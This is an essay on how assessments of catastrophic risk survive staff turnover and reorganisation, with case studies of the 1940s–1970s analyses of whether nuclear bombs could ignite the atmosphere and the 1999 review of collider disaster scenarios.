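# How Assessments of Catastrophic Risk Survive, or Fail to Survive, Changes of Staff and Priorities

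## How an organisation loses a risk assessment

A risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, together with the evidence and assumptions behind it. When the harm is common, mistakes soon become clear. An insurer who misjudges the rate of burglary finds out within a year or two. People who assess catastrophic risks will most likely retire without learning whether they were right, because the harm may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year, or may be decades away. Their assessment is useful only if somebody else still has it, understands it and acts on it after they have gone.

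Organisations often lose risk assessments when teams break up, money moves elsewhere, or a new minister or chief executive has other interests. Scholars of public administration call this institutional amnesia, the loss over time of knowledge that an organisation once had and still needs. Institutional memory is the knowledge an organisation can still retrieve and use after the people who learned it have left. Both terms are metaphors and can mislead, because an organisation has no mind. Its knowledge is held by staff, in files and procedures, and by outsiders who follow its work, and it can be lost from any of these while remaining in the others.

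Defence and nuclear engineering have long had this problem, and it has arisen more recently in artificial intelligence, where companies and public bodies have begun to assess catastrophes that have never happened.

### The conclusion, the reasoning, the assumptions and the duty

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the parts of an assessment. In 1990 six engineers study an old dam and conclude that the chance of a flood running over the top is below 1 in 1,000 a year. This figure is a probability bound, meaning they argue that the true probability is no higher. They have not estimated the probability itself, which might be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000, because the bound was enough for the decision at hand.

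The figure comes from forty pages of calculation, which hold only if the rainfall of the past sixty years is a fair guide to the next sixty and the operators keep the water two metres below the crest in winter. A record of assumptions is a written list of the conditions under which a conclusion holds.

The ministry also orders its dam-safety office to repeat the study every ten years, and sooner if anyone proposes to raise the water level. The order is a mandate, which is any law, order or decision that requires a body to make an assessment. The office is the custodian, the person or body responsible for keeping the assessment current. The ten-year date and any proposal to raise the water level are review triggers, which are dates, events or changes of conditions, set in advance, that require a new assessment.

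Twenty years later, people will probably still remember the conclusion, because it is short and comforting and they repeat it. Everyone at the dam may know that it is safe, but if nobody can find the forty pages behind that conclusion, nobody can say whether a new run of wet winters matters. The wording also tends to become less precise. "Below 1 in 1,000 a year, if the water stays low in winter" becomes "about 1 in 1,000", then "safe".

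An organisation may also have the calculation on file but no record of its assumptions, perhaps because nobody wrote one. The winter water level appears on page 23 as one number among hundreds. A manager who raises the level for sound commercial reasons has no way of knowing that the assessment depended on it. This loss is hard to notice because the file looks complete.

The duty to review a risk assessment can lapse even when the rest of the assessment is kept on file, for example if a reorganisation abolishes the dam-safety office. The duty can also survive after the rest is lost. A new team then copies the old figure into a new template every ten years, which meets the mandate without assessing the risk.

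### Six authors, ten years

Turnover is the share of staff who leave a post or an organisation in a year. If each of the six engineers has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, the expected share still in place after *t* years is 0.8 to the power *t*, which is 33% after five years and 11% after ten. The first ten-year review therefore has a (1 − 0.107)⁶, or 51%, chance of falling due when the office no longer employs anyone who took part in the original study.

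The result is sensitive to the rate:

| Turnover a year | Share left after 5 years | Share left after 10 years | Chance that none of six is left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 8% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 51% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 84% |

Turnover in some real offices is as high as in the bottom row. In the early 2010s The Independent reported turnover of up to 30% in some British government departments, citing an analysis by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The institute's *Moving on* later put the cost of excessive civil service turnover at up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost output, and judged the indirect costs, including weakened institutional memory, to be higher still. Rates differ a good deal from place to place. Researchers who analysed records going back to 2000 told Futurum Careers' *How and why do governments forget?*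 (2023) that turnover is lower in Australia's public service than in New Zealand's or Britain's. In all three countries it is highest in the prime minister's department and lowest in the foreign ministry.

The arithmetic assumes that the chance of leaving is constant and that people leave independently of one another. Both assumptions are wrong, and they bias the result in opposite directions. The first makes the loss of the whole team look too likely. If three people leave at 35% a year and the other three at 5%, the average at the start is still 20%, but the chance that nobody remains after ten years drops from 51% to 6%, because at least one of the three who rarely leave is likely to stay.

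Departures that happen together have the opposite effect. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that the ministry disbands the whole team, and that ordinary departures make up the rest of the 20%. Each engineer is as likely to leave as before, but the chance that none is left after ten years rises to 69%. The same researchers told Futurum Careers, without the numbers, that experienced staff can teach new ones when people leave gradually, but not when a whole team leaves at once.

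Allott (2025), in the magazine Civil Service World, describes a team that did leave all at once. In spring 2011 Kathy Melling belonged to a cross-government group of policy experts at Britain's Department of Health, which the new coalition government was disbanding to save money. She stayed late on the last day to archive the group's work. A smaller team was to carry it on, but there was no formal handover, so she sent colleagues her personal email address. Within weeks they were writing to her. They were rebuilding the work from scratch and did not know where the archive was. Her team's turnover that year was 100% by the definition above, and its knowledge survived because she had sent an email that no procedure required.

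The model is too pessimistic in treating anyone who changes post as gone, because a colleague who has moved to another department may still be available to answer questions.

Turnover matters more when a hazard is rare, because the job itself does not teach new staff what their predecessors knew. If the annual risk is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a thirty-year career without an event is 0.999³⁰, or 97%. Even at 1 in 100 a year, it is 74%. An uneventful career is also weak evidence about which estimate is right. Its probability is 97.0% if the annual risk is 1 in 1,000 and 99.97% if it is 1 in 100,000. Thirty uneventful years therefore shift the odds between those estimates by only 3%, though they make the assessment feel like needless worry.

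### Research on forgetting in government

Pollitt (2000), in *Institutional Amnesia*, found that books on public management paid little attention to institutional memory. The indexes of ten well-known ones had 137 entries for change, innovation and learning, but only one for anything to do with memory. He defined institutional amnesia as a decline in public bodies' ability and willingness to use past experience that might be relevant. Staff may never write a decision down, or may lose the record. The record may exist where nobody can get at it quickly, as happened to Melling's successors, or it may be easy to find but nobody thinks to look. An official of the European Commission told Pollitt that the Commission had plenty of past evaluations on file, but that staff had no time to read them and changed posts so often that some did not know the files existed.

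Pollitt blamed four developments that make one another worse. Governments reorganised constantly. Britain's National Health Service, for example, went through major restructurings in 1982, 1984, 1989–91, 1995 and 1997–98. Records moved from paper to electronic form and then from one kind of software to the next, with losses at each move. Fewer people spent their whole careers in public service. And it became fashionable management doctrine that the past was irrelevant or even dangerous to consult. His remarks on electronic records apply directly to the record of an assessment's assumptions. Readers need to know who made a document, for what purpose and in what circumstances to judge how far to trust it, and electronic files lose that context more easily than paper ones did.

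His evidence is a series of vignettes, and he acknowledged that nobody had done the research to show how widespread the problem was. He also noticed that forgetful organisations can be stubborn and keep following procedures long after circumstances have changed, which in this report's terms means that a conclusion has outlived its reasons.

In *Explaining institutional amnesia in government* (2019), Alastair Stark, a political scientist at the University of Queensland, examined why some agencies forget more than others. He traced what had become of the lessons from four public inquiries into disasters, drawing on 100 interviews with ministers, officials and public-sector leaders. According to *Why government agencies forget* (2019), a research brief from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), the inquiries covered the English floods of 2007, the Christchurch earthquake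 of 2011 (185 deaths), the "Black Saturday" bushfires of 2009 in the Australian state of Victoria (173 deaths), and the outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS in Ontario (44 deaths).

Interviewees most often blamed churn, but the study found three other causes. Some agencies could not build a reform into their existing procedures. ANZSOG reports that the lessons on floods, bushfires and earthquakes all had to pass through complicated planning law, where some had stalled and officials were already forgetting them. Some forgetting was deliberate, because it suited people to move on. And some agencies had nobody left who could explain why things were done as they were. Memory also varied with the type of agency. Central departments, close to the prime minister or premier, attract ambitious officials who soon leave, and they have the shortest memories. Departments with a single field of policy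 do somewhat better, partly because outside interest groups keep reminding them. Expert agencies do best, because specialists stay to build their expertise and treat preserving memory as part of the job.

It is hard to choose which office should keep an assessment of a rare catastrophe. An office near the head of government has direct access to decision-makers but will probably lose the assessment soonest. One remedy in Stark's material avoids this choice. Victoria appointed an independent monitor whose only job was to keep checking whether agencies were carrying out the bushfire commission's recommendations, and this kept the commitments from being dropped.

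All four of his cases began with a disaster and a public inquiry, so memory started at its strongest, yet parts of it were fading within about ten years. A hazard that has never struck has no inquiry and no bereaved families to keep asking questions. Its lessons would probably not last longer, though the study cannot establish this.

Stark and Head, in *Institutional amnesia and public policy*, report that senior practitioners regard amnesia as a serious threat to government performance. They too drew on 100 interviews in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, apparently the same ones, so it is safer to count the two papers as one body of evidence. The interviews show what experienced people believe. Long-serving staff in most organisations think newcomers have lost something, and they are not always right. Stark and Head offer their claims about how amnesia affects policy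 as hypotheses for others to test.

Corbett, Grube and colleagues raise a different objection in *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?*, which is that researchers usually mistake memory for something static, the knowledge a department holds in its files. They propose a dynamic view, in which memory consists of stories that people tell one another, across agencies and outside government, with the documents as supporting material. They tested the idea on four policies in Britain, New Zealand and Australia, using 40 interviews.

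Britain planned to make all new homes zero-carbon by 2016, but the government dropped the policy in 2015. Much of the technical knowledge sat in the Zero Carbon Hub, a body that government and industry funded jointly. When the policy ended, money went to keeping the Hub's publications online, and its director set up a company with the same technical staff to continue the work. The knowledge survived because it was held outside the ministry. In Tasmania, by contrast, officials who had written a plan against family violence realised only afterwards that colleagues had a checklist from an earlier bushfire task force that would have helped them. Nobody had told them about it at the right moment. New Zealand's justice agencies relied on the old method of writing everything down. One of their managers thought that good procedures could outlast individuals, "so long as everybody doesn't change at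 once", which again assumes that staff leave independently of one another.

Corbett and colleagues do not want to abolish files. They concede that stories fade too, and that a false story can last if it suits someone, giving the example of the dossier on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Risk assessments pose a further difficulty, because a story can convey a conclusion and a reason to care about it but is poorly suited to conveying a probability bound with five conditions attached. Those details have to be written down, and officials have reasons not to do so, especially when the details include doubts and weak assumptions. Catherine Haddon of the Institute for Government told Allott that freedom-of-information law and public inquiries have made people nervous, and less candid in the written record.

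Some offices employ people to connect the two kinds of memory. Robin Butler, who headed Britain's civil service from 1988 to 1998, told Allott that most departments closed their historical sections in the 1990s to save money. The Foreign Office kept its own, and its research analysts still sit in on policy meetings, supply the history and keep a record of what people say. Foreign ministries also have the lowest staff turnover, so it is hard to know how much of their better memory is due to the historians.

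The largest study so far is *Memory and Institutional Amnesia in Government* (Stark, Gajurel and colleagues, 2026), which compares the public services of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It finds amnesia in all three and traces it to culture, working relationships and how officials make sense of the past, as well as to the state of the files. *Institutional Amnesia and Public Administration*, by the same team, notes that the field's central claim, that a lack of memory makes history repeat itself harmfully, never had much theory or data behind it, and examines the claim using a survey of 1,608 people and 75 interviews. After twenty-five years of research, it is well established that public bodies forget and that their senior staff mind, but much less certain how much damage the forgetting does.

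### Measuring the decay

Factories can put a number on forgetting, because every unit of output shows how much skill went into it. The best-known case is the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War. The labour needed for each ship fell steeply as the yards gained experience. Economists describe this with a learning curve: hours per ship equal *aQ*⁻ᵇ, where *Q* is the number of ships built so far and *a* and *b* are constants. On that formula a yard never gets worse, since *Q* can only grow. To allow for forgetting, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple in 1990 replaced *Q* with a stock of experience *K* that can shrink from month to month:

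*K*ₜ = λ*K*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ

Here *q*ₜ is the month's output and λ is the fraction of earlier experience that still counts, so nothing decays if λ is 1. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog essay by kingcnut that quotes the complexity researcher César Hidalgo, reports that the three found losses of 15% to 25% a month. A yard that stopped building for a year would keep 14% of its experience at the lower rate and 3% at the higher.

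These figures did not hold up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records in the National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard needs more hours to build an unfamiliar type of ship, and in cruder data that increase looks like forgetting. Hidalgo gives Thompson's corrected rate as 3% to 6% a month, which would halve a yard's knowledge in one to two years. Thompson himself says the true rate may well be zero.

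A second dispute is over how much of the loss comes from people leaving. Argote and her colleagues could not link the decay in the shipyards to hiring and firing. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011), Brachet and David had better data, on ambulance companies and their individual workers, that let them separate the skill people lose while they stay from the skill that leaves with them. They found both effects, and the loss from turnover was twice as large. Moon, Bergemann and colleagues (2023) found that turnover in the supply chain of a big consumer-electronics manufacturer weakened the sharing of knowledge between neighbours on the assembly line. They estimated the added direct cost at between 206 and 274 million dollars.

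Evidence from the aircraft industry suggests the opposite. The Minneapolis Fed describes how Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, economists who had worked on costs at the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, compared the cost of building airliners before and after a strike. Strikers get out of practice, but supervisors and managers keep working, so researchers can distinguish what workers forget from what the firm forgets. Their paper, *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, concludes that other studies overstate forgetting because they lack data on the other things that disrupt production.

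These results conflict less than they seem to. Most of an ambulance crew's skill belongs to its members and leaves with them, whereas an airliner programme keeps its drawings, tooling and layers of supervision when workers go. A six-person team that assesses a rare hazard is probably more like the ambulance crew, unless it writes down far more than such teams usually do.

None of the monthly rates applies to risk assessments, though. A shipyard discovers what it has forgotten when it builds its next ship, but an office that has lost the reasoning behind a flood estimate doesn't notice, because none of its work in an ordinary year depends on that reasoning.

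### The case for forgetting

Old lessons can be wrong or out of date. *Institutional Amnesia in Government* (Stark 2024), an essay commissioned by New Zealand's Public Service Commission, collects the arguments for discarding some of them. The organisational scholars Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips argue that firms need to unlearn old routines deliberately, because if those routines stay in place, staff only partly adopt the new ones and the two conflict. Turnover also has benefits, since people who change posts take their knowledge to other parts of government, and their successors are free of habits that nobody would choose today. William Mosher and Donald Kingsley, two American scholars of personnel administration, wrote in 1936 that no single rate of turnover is right for every establishment, but that it should be high enough to prevent stagnation. Later theorists described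 the relation between turnover and performance as an inverted U, with performance highest at a moderate rate of turnover.

One Tasmanian official warned Corbett and colleagues about people in meetings who remember that something failed ten years ago and are sure it will fail again.

Stark says that nobody can specify how much an organisation should forget, and that each has to judge for itself. It needs to forget enough to break with bad practice, but remember enough that the bad practice serves as a warning and does not return under a new name. Staff should move around, but the organisation should retain the reasons for what they do.

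This is sensible advice for ordinary policy, because a department can usually relearn a forgotten lesson quickly. If it forgets that a reform failed and tries it again, the reform will fail visibly within a few years. The department will lose money and be embarrassed, but it will relearn the lesson. If it forgets a hazard with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year, it will relearn the lesson only when the event happens. The case for forgetting is therefore much weaker for catastrophic risk than for hospital management.

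An organisation can lose some parts of a risk assessment and keep others. Unfortunately, people remember the conclusion longest, although it is the part an organisation can most safely forget for a while. A new team that has never heard the conclusion is well placed to check it, because the team has no reputation invested in the answer. To do so, it needs a review trigger to prompt the check and a record of the assumptions to examine.

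### The choice of cases

The nine cases below come from defence, science, technology policy and AI. They begin with the wartime question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and end with the public bodies that now assess AI. All concern harms that are rare, distant or unprecedented, and in one case, the tsunami estimate at Fukushima, the harm occurred. For each case, the public record is good enough to examine who kept the assessment, what caused people to redo it, what one generation of staff failed to pass to the next, and what happened then.

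Good records exist where somebody took care of them, or where investigators dug them out after a disaster. If an office has completely lost its assessment of a hazard that has not yet struck, a historian has nothing to find. The cases in this report are therefore not a random sample, and the share that turned out well can't be used to estimate how often assessments survive in general.

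## Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, 1942 to 1979

In the summer of 1942 about eight physicists met at the University of California, Berkeley, to work out how an atomic bomb would behave. One of them, Edward Teller, already had a bigger weapon in mind, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. He asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei also release energy when they fuse. If that energy made further nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

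Hans Bethe, who was in the room, described what happened next in a 1991 interview. The journalist John Horgan published it in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the group's leader, was alarmed and went to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Bethe stayed behind, looked at the problem and found a runaway reaction "incredibly unlikely". A scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which built the bomb, gives a shorter account in which Bethe went away for an hour, came back and said "rubbish".

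Sources disagree even on the date of Oppenheimer's journey. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, write that he left Berkeley in the summer of 1942 and talked to Compton at a holiday house in Michigan. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) says he left Los Alamos in July 1943. The earlier date agrees with Bethe's account.

Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted the answer, but Compton did not. According to Bethe, Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculation nor the better ones that followed, so the danger was still "spooking in his mind" years later. James Conant, another of the project's senior administrators, wrote that when the first test lit up the sky in July 1945, his immediate thought was that the air had caught fire. Bethe told Horgan that he was worried that morning about a part he had helped to design failing, and that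 the thought of the air igniting had not crossed his mind.

### Energy gained and energy lost

Before the laboratory had written up its own answer, Bethe (1946) replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on nuclear policy, to people who feared that the Navy's coming bomb tests might ignite the sea. He wrote that the air or water around a bomb reaches about 1 million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million, and even there nuclear burning is so slow that the sun would need several million years to use up its carbon. A star keeps burning because its radiation escapes slowly enough to keep it hot, whereas a small ball of hot air or water loses its radiation almost at once.

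Bethe needed no secret data for any of this. He also wrote that before anyone tested an improved bomb, a detailed examination of that particular bomb would be "absolutely essential". This is a review trigger, although he could not enforce it.

Five months later, and thirteen months after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished the classified report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually called LA-602. They imagined a region of air at a very high temperature and compared two rates.

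The first is the rate at which the region gains energy from fusion. It depends on how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, which is expressed as a cross section, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured the cross section for nitrogen, so the three assumed that practically every collision with enough energy would cause fusion, which gave a value of about two barns (the usual unit). They also assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electron-volts, the yield of the most energetic outcome they thought worth considering, though many would release less.

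The second is the rate at which the region loses energy. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them, and electrons that swerve past a nucleus give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away and do nothing to keep the reaction going. The three called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost as radiation per second ÷ energy gained from fusion per second

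When the safety factor is above 1, the hot region cools and the reaction stops. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, an anonymous essay on the LessWrong forum, works through the result. The safety factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures and falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 120 billion degrees.

The air would first have to reach that temperature, which is more than 100,000 times the figure Bethe gave for air near a bomb, so the 60% margin is safer than it looks. The heat would also have to fill a sphere 57 metres in radius. In anything smaller, the fast particles that fusion produces would escape before sharing their energy with other nuclei. The first test bomb fell short of heating such a sphere by a factor of about a hundred million, according to an estimate in the LessWrong essay. Electrons in a fireball that large would also lose energy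 by colliding with light, in a form of Compton scattering.

Where the physics was uncertain, the three followed a stated policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They wrote down their assumptions, so a later reader could tell which numbers were measurements and which were deliberate overestimates. They concluded that the critical temperatures could not be reached without bombs that greatly exceeded those then under consideration. On the last page they allowed for a remote chance that the air could burn in a more complicated way than they had modelled, and called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and its experimental basis poor.

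The abstract of LA-602, which ends with the word "impossible", is more confident than the report's last page. Later writers have mostly quoted the abstract, and have cut it to suit their story. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* keeps the reassuring end but leaves out the sentence on the falling safety factor, which the three physicists had called the only disquieting feature of their result. Wiescher and Langanke discuss the safety factor, but their quotation stops just before the sentence explaining why even far bigger bombs would not ignite the air. They present the passage as a warning that the danger remained. Readers of the two articles would therefore get different ideas of what LA-602 concluded.

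The project's own historian, David Hawkins, had already made the result sound more certain in a 1947 technical history, which Nautilus quotes. He wrote that losses would exceed gains "by a reasonable factor" and that the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere was assured by science and common sense. He left out the figure of 1.6 and the request for more work.

### Larger bombs and a measurement

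On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. The first atomic test, in 1945, had released the energy of 20 kilotons of TNT. The new weapons would reach 20 megatons, a thousand times as much, so LA-602's simplest argument for safety no longer covered them. A more powerful explosion heats a larger volume of air, so less of the energy escapes before nitrogen can react, and any rise in temperature lowers the safety factor. Wiescher and Langanke add that underwater tests made the question more serious, because water is denser than air and contains more hydrogen.

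The reassessment had a theoretical and an experimental part. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Yale, reviewed the theory in a 1952 paper. *Gregory Breit*, a short biography from the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation, credits his calculations with easing fears about the hydrogen bomb. It also says that Manhattan Project officials hired him for this work, although the project had closed in the 1940s.

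The experiment measured the weakest number in LA-602, the cross section, which had been a guess. The energy gain is directly proportional to this number, so if the true value is half the assumed one, the safety factor doubles. Unlike most assessments of catastrophic risk, LA-602 depended on a single quantity that could be measured.

Alexander Zucker did the work. He arrived in August 1950, soon after his doctorate, at Y-12, a plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee that had separated uranium during the war. By November he and Royce Jones had a working source of nitrogen atoms stripped of three electrons. Starting in the spring of 1951, he spent about nine months fitting a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles in a spiral, into the magnet of one of the old uranium separators. He and Harry Reynolds then fired nitrogen at nitrogen and found the cross section too small for ignition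 to be a credible threat. The essay on LessWrong cites a 1976 measurement that suggests the cross section probably never exceeds one barn. On LA-602's other assumptions, that would raise the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to at least 3.2.

The plant's history does not date the result, so it is uncertain how long before the first full hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, the result came.

Accounts also differ on whether Zucker knew what his measurements were for. Wiescher and Langanke report a remark of his own, that for security reasons nobody directly told him and his fellow experimenters why anyone wanted the data. In Y-12's version, his task from the start was to find out whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Zucker's own recollection deserves more weight, I'd be tempted to say, 

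but the two versions are closer than they look. "Not directly told" leaves room for a good guess, and the plant's history dates from after his retirement in 1993, when the purpose was no longer a secret. If he really was in the dark, the people who best understood the measurement could not judge whether it covered the energies that mattered, and somebody with clearance had to make the connection for them. Zucker and his colleagues published results in open journals in 1953, where other physicists could find the numbers but not the reason for them.

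### A magazine article and a recalculation

In November 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He warned that a nuclear explosion might set off the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans. The magazine had printed Bethe's answer to the same fear twenty-nine years earlier.

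Dudley's physics was muddled, but his article prompted a new assessment, which no mandate had done. An official at the Energy Research and Development Administration, the agency then responsible for American nuclear weapons, asked Lawrence Livermore Laboratory for its view. The laboratory's director replied on 23 December in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). He first declined to clear up Dudley's confusion over "aether energy" and the earth's gravitational field, then cited LA-602, Bethe's article and Breit's paper, and reported a new calculation.

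Like Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, the Livermore physicists used assumptions that exaggerated the danger. For nitrogen fusing with nitrogen, they set the cross section at five times the geometric size of the nuclei at high energies, and held it at one barn even at low energies, where the electrical repulsion between nuclei makes fusion extremely rare. They set the rates of all other reactions at ten to a thousand times the measured values. They then modeled the release of 375 megatons into the air in a small fraction of a microsecond. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded 50 megatons. In the model, the air near the source cooled quickly as radiation carried the heat away, and the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the source.

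For the sea, they assumed a 500-megaton source and more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily. Fusion added 0.006% to the source's energy. The reaction did not spread even in a model sea of pure heavy water.

Batzel also addressed a chain reaction that the main argument of LA-602 did not cover. The physicist J. R. McNally had suggested that particles from one reaction could trigger the next directly, without first heating the air. The measured reaction rates were more than ten times too low to sustain such a chain, and other reactions would absorb the particles needed to continue it. This ruled out one of the more complicated modes of burning that the 1946 report had left open.

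All this took less than two months. Batzel said this was possible because the physics of thermonuclear burning was central to the laboratory's weapons work, which had given it years of data and detailed computer models. The skill had survived because Livermore used it every day in that work, although nobody had kept a team together to study atmospheric ignition. Research on the effects of nuclear war did not have this advantage. The earlier papers were also still available, with their report numbers and dates. An office like the imaginary dam-safety office, whose ordinary work never involves the old calculation, could not count on having either the skill or the papers.

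In a reply to Dudley published in the *Bulletin* in 1976, Bethe wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Dudley conceded some points and raised new ones, including hydrogen fusing with hydrogen in the ocean. The editor then closed the correspondence, saying another reply from Bethe might set off more replies than the magazine could handle.

A fuller public answer came in July 1979, when the Livermore physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published their analysis in *Physical Review A*. Batzel had listed it as in preparation three and a half years before. They asked what conditions a self-spreading nuclear explosion would need in an atmosphere or an ocean, and concluded that the earth does not meet them under any circumstances. The sea would need about twenty times as much deuterium as it has to burn, and even then it would take an explosion of about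 20 million megatons, or 400,000 times the Tsar Bomba, to set it off. An assessment that states such conditions is much easier to hand on than a verdict, because a reader who has never met anyone from Livermore can compare a proposed bomb with them and see how far off it is.

### What secrecy did

Batzel's letter went to six named people and a file. One of the six, Lowell Wood, went on to publish, but for more than three years the best existing calculation was of no use to the readers Dudley had frightened.

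LA-602 stayed secret for much longer. Batzel says that it and Breit's paper were declassified on 2 February 1973, and Nautilus also gives 1973. Wiescher and Langanke say 1979. The earlier date is far more likely to be right, because a letter written in 1975 could hardly have listed the report as declassified if it was still secret. If so, the report was secret for twenty-six years and had been public for almost three when Dudley's article came out.

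LA-602 was free to read on the Los Alamos website when Adrian Kent began writing *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), but it had been removed by the time he finished. The laboratory's library cited a directive from the National Nuclear Security Administration. Kent, a Cambridge physicist who had come to the story through a dispute over the Brookhaven particle collider, supposed that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had prompted the removal. LA-602 is online again.

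Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics who admitted that he knew little about nuclei, wrote to Bethe in early 1946 that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He was more afraid that the public would one day learn how flimsy the argument for safety had been and turn against science altogether. The argument was in fact fairly strong, but secrecy kept its fullest version from anyone who might have wanted to check it, and in the meantime a number became public.

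### Three in a million

The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In a passage that Inside Science reprints, she wrote that Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been above "approximately three in one million". The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued.

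LA-602 contains no such figure and nothing from which to derive one. Its safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of two energy rates. To convert it into odds, someone would have had to estimate the chance that the assumptions were wrong by more than 60% in the dangerous direction, and there is no sign that anyone tried. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. In 2000 he asked Bethe, through an intermediary, where it came from. Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

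It is not even certain that Compton said it. In his reply to Dudley, Bethe blamed Buck, who he thought had completely misunderstood her subject. Nautilus points out that many of her quotations repeat, nearly word for word, a memoir Compton published in 1956, and questions how much of the interview took place. Kent argues that Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected a published claim that he had gambled with the future of humanity. Compton's silence is weak evidence, but by Bethe's account he had never seen the calculations, so he might well have given a figure from memory or impression.

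Buck's readers had the figure of three in a million fourteen years before they could have read the report. Dudley quoted it in 1975 as the probability itself. Later accounts have given different figures. In 2015 Horgan put the odds at slightly less than "one in three million", which is about a ninth of three in a million. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI developers should estimate the probability of losing control of a superhuman system, which they named the Compton constant. They called the original story apocryphal and gave its figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, or thirty in a million.

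The Guardian's article on their proposal, preserved by News Sniffer as *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, again gives the figure as one in three million. The sentence is so close to Horgan's that it was probably copied from his article. The Guardian's figure differs by a factor of ninety from the one in the paper it was reporting on. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* turns the calculation into a set of tests that Compton carried out himself.

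By July 2026 some versions of the story no longer included the number. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who had signed a petition for a slower pace of AI development, compared the AI race with the Manhattan Project, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said the scientists thought they might "ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and went ahead with the test anyway. This version has the wrong gas and omits Bethe's calculation and the work that followed it. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* calls the idea that the project tested its bomb while unsure of the outcome entirely false. That rebuttal is right about Bethe and the other theorists who had done the calculations, but less clearly right about Compton, who had the authority to object and had never seen the calculations.

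## Whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, 1999 to 2026

In 1999 physicists again had to say whether an experiment could end the world, and this time magazine readers raised the question before the experiment began. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory on Long Island, was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes the nuclei of gold atoms together at nearly the speed of light to recreate the state of matter just after the Big Bang. When *Scientific American* described the machine that March, alarmed readers asked whether it might make a black hole. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek answered them in the magazine. He dismissed black holes but raised a different danger, a particle called a strangelet that might turn ordinary matter into more of itself. He thought this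 implausible too, but compared it to a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the world's oceans.

The Sunday Times ran the story in July, and Brookhaven received worried letters from several continents. On 19 July the laboratory's director, John Marburger, said in a press release that responsible scientists had concluded there was "no chance" of a disaster (quoted in Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*). The four physicists Marburger asked to review the question, including Wilczek, did not finish until the end of September.

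### Black holes, the vacuum and strangelets

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) considered three possible disasters and found that theory, evidence or both firmly ruled out each one.

A black hole forms when enough mass *M* is packed into a small enough radius *R* that the ratio 2*GM*/*Rc*² reaches 1, where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* is the speed of light. The four physicists assumed that all the energy of a collision was packed into the smallest space they could justify, and calculated a ratio of 10⁻²².

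The second fear concerns empty space, which physicists call the vacuum. It may not be in its lowest-energy state. A violent enough collision could then tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Most of the review dealt with strangelets, which are small lumps of hypothetical strange matter. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, and some theorists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. Nobody has ever seen any. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would repel other nuclei. A negatively charged one would pull in a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and repeat the process until it had consumed the Earth.

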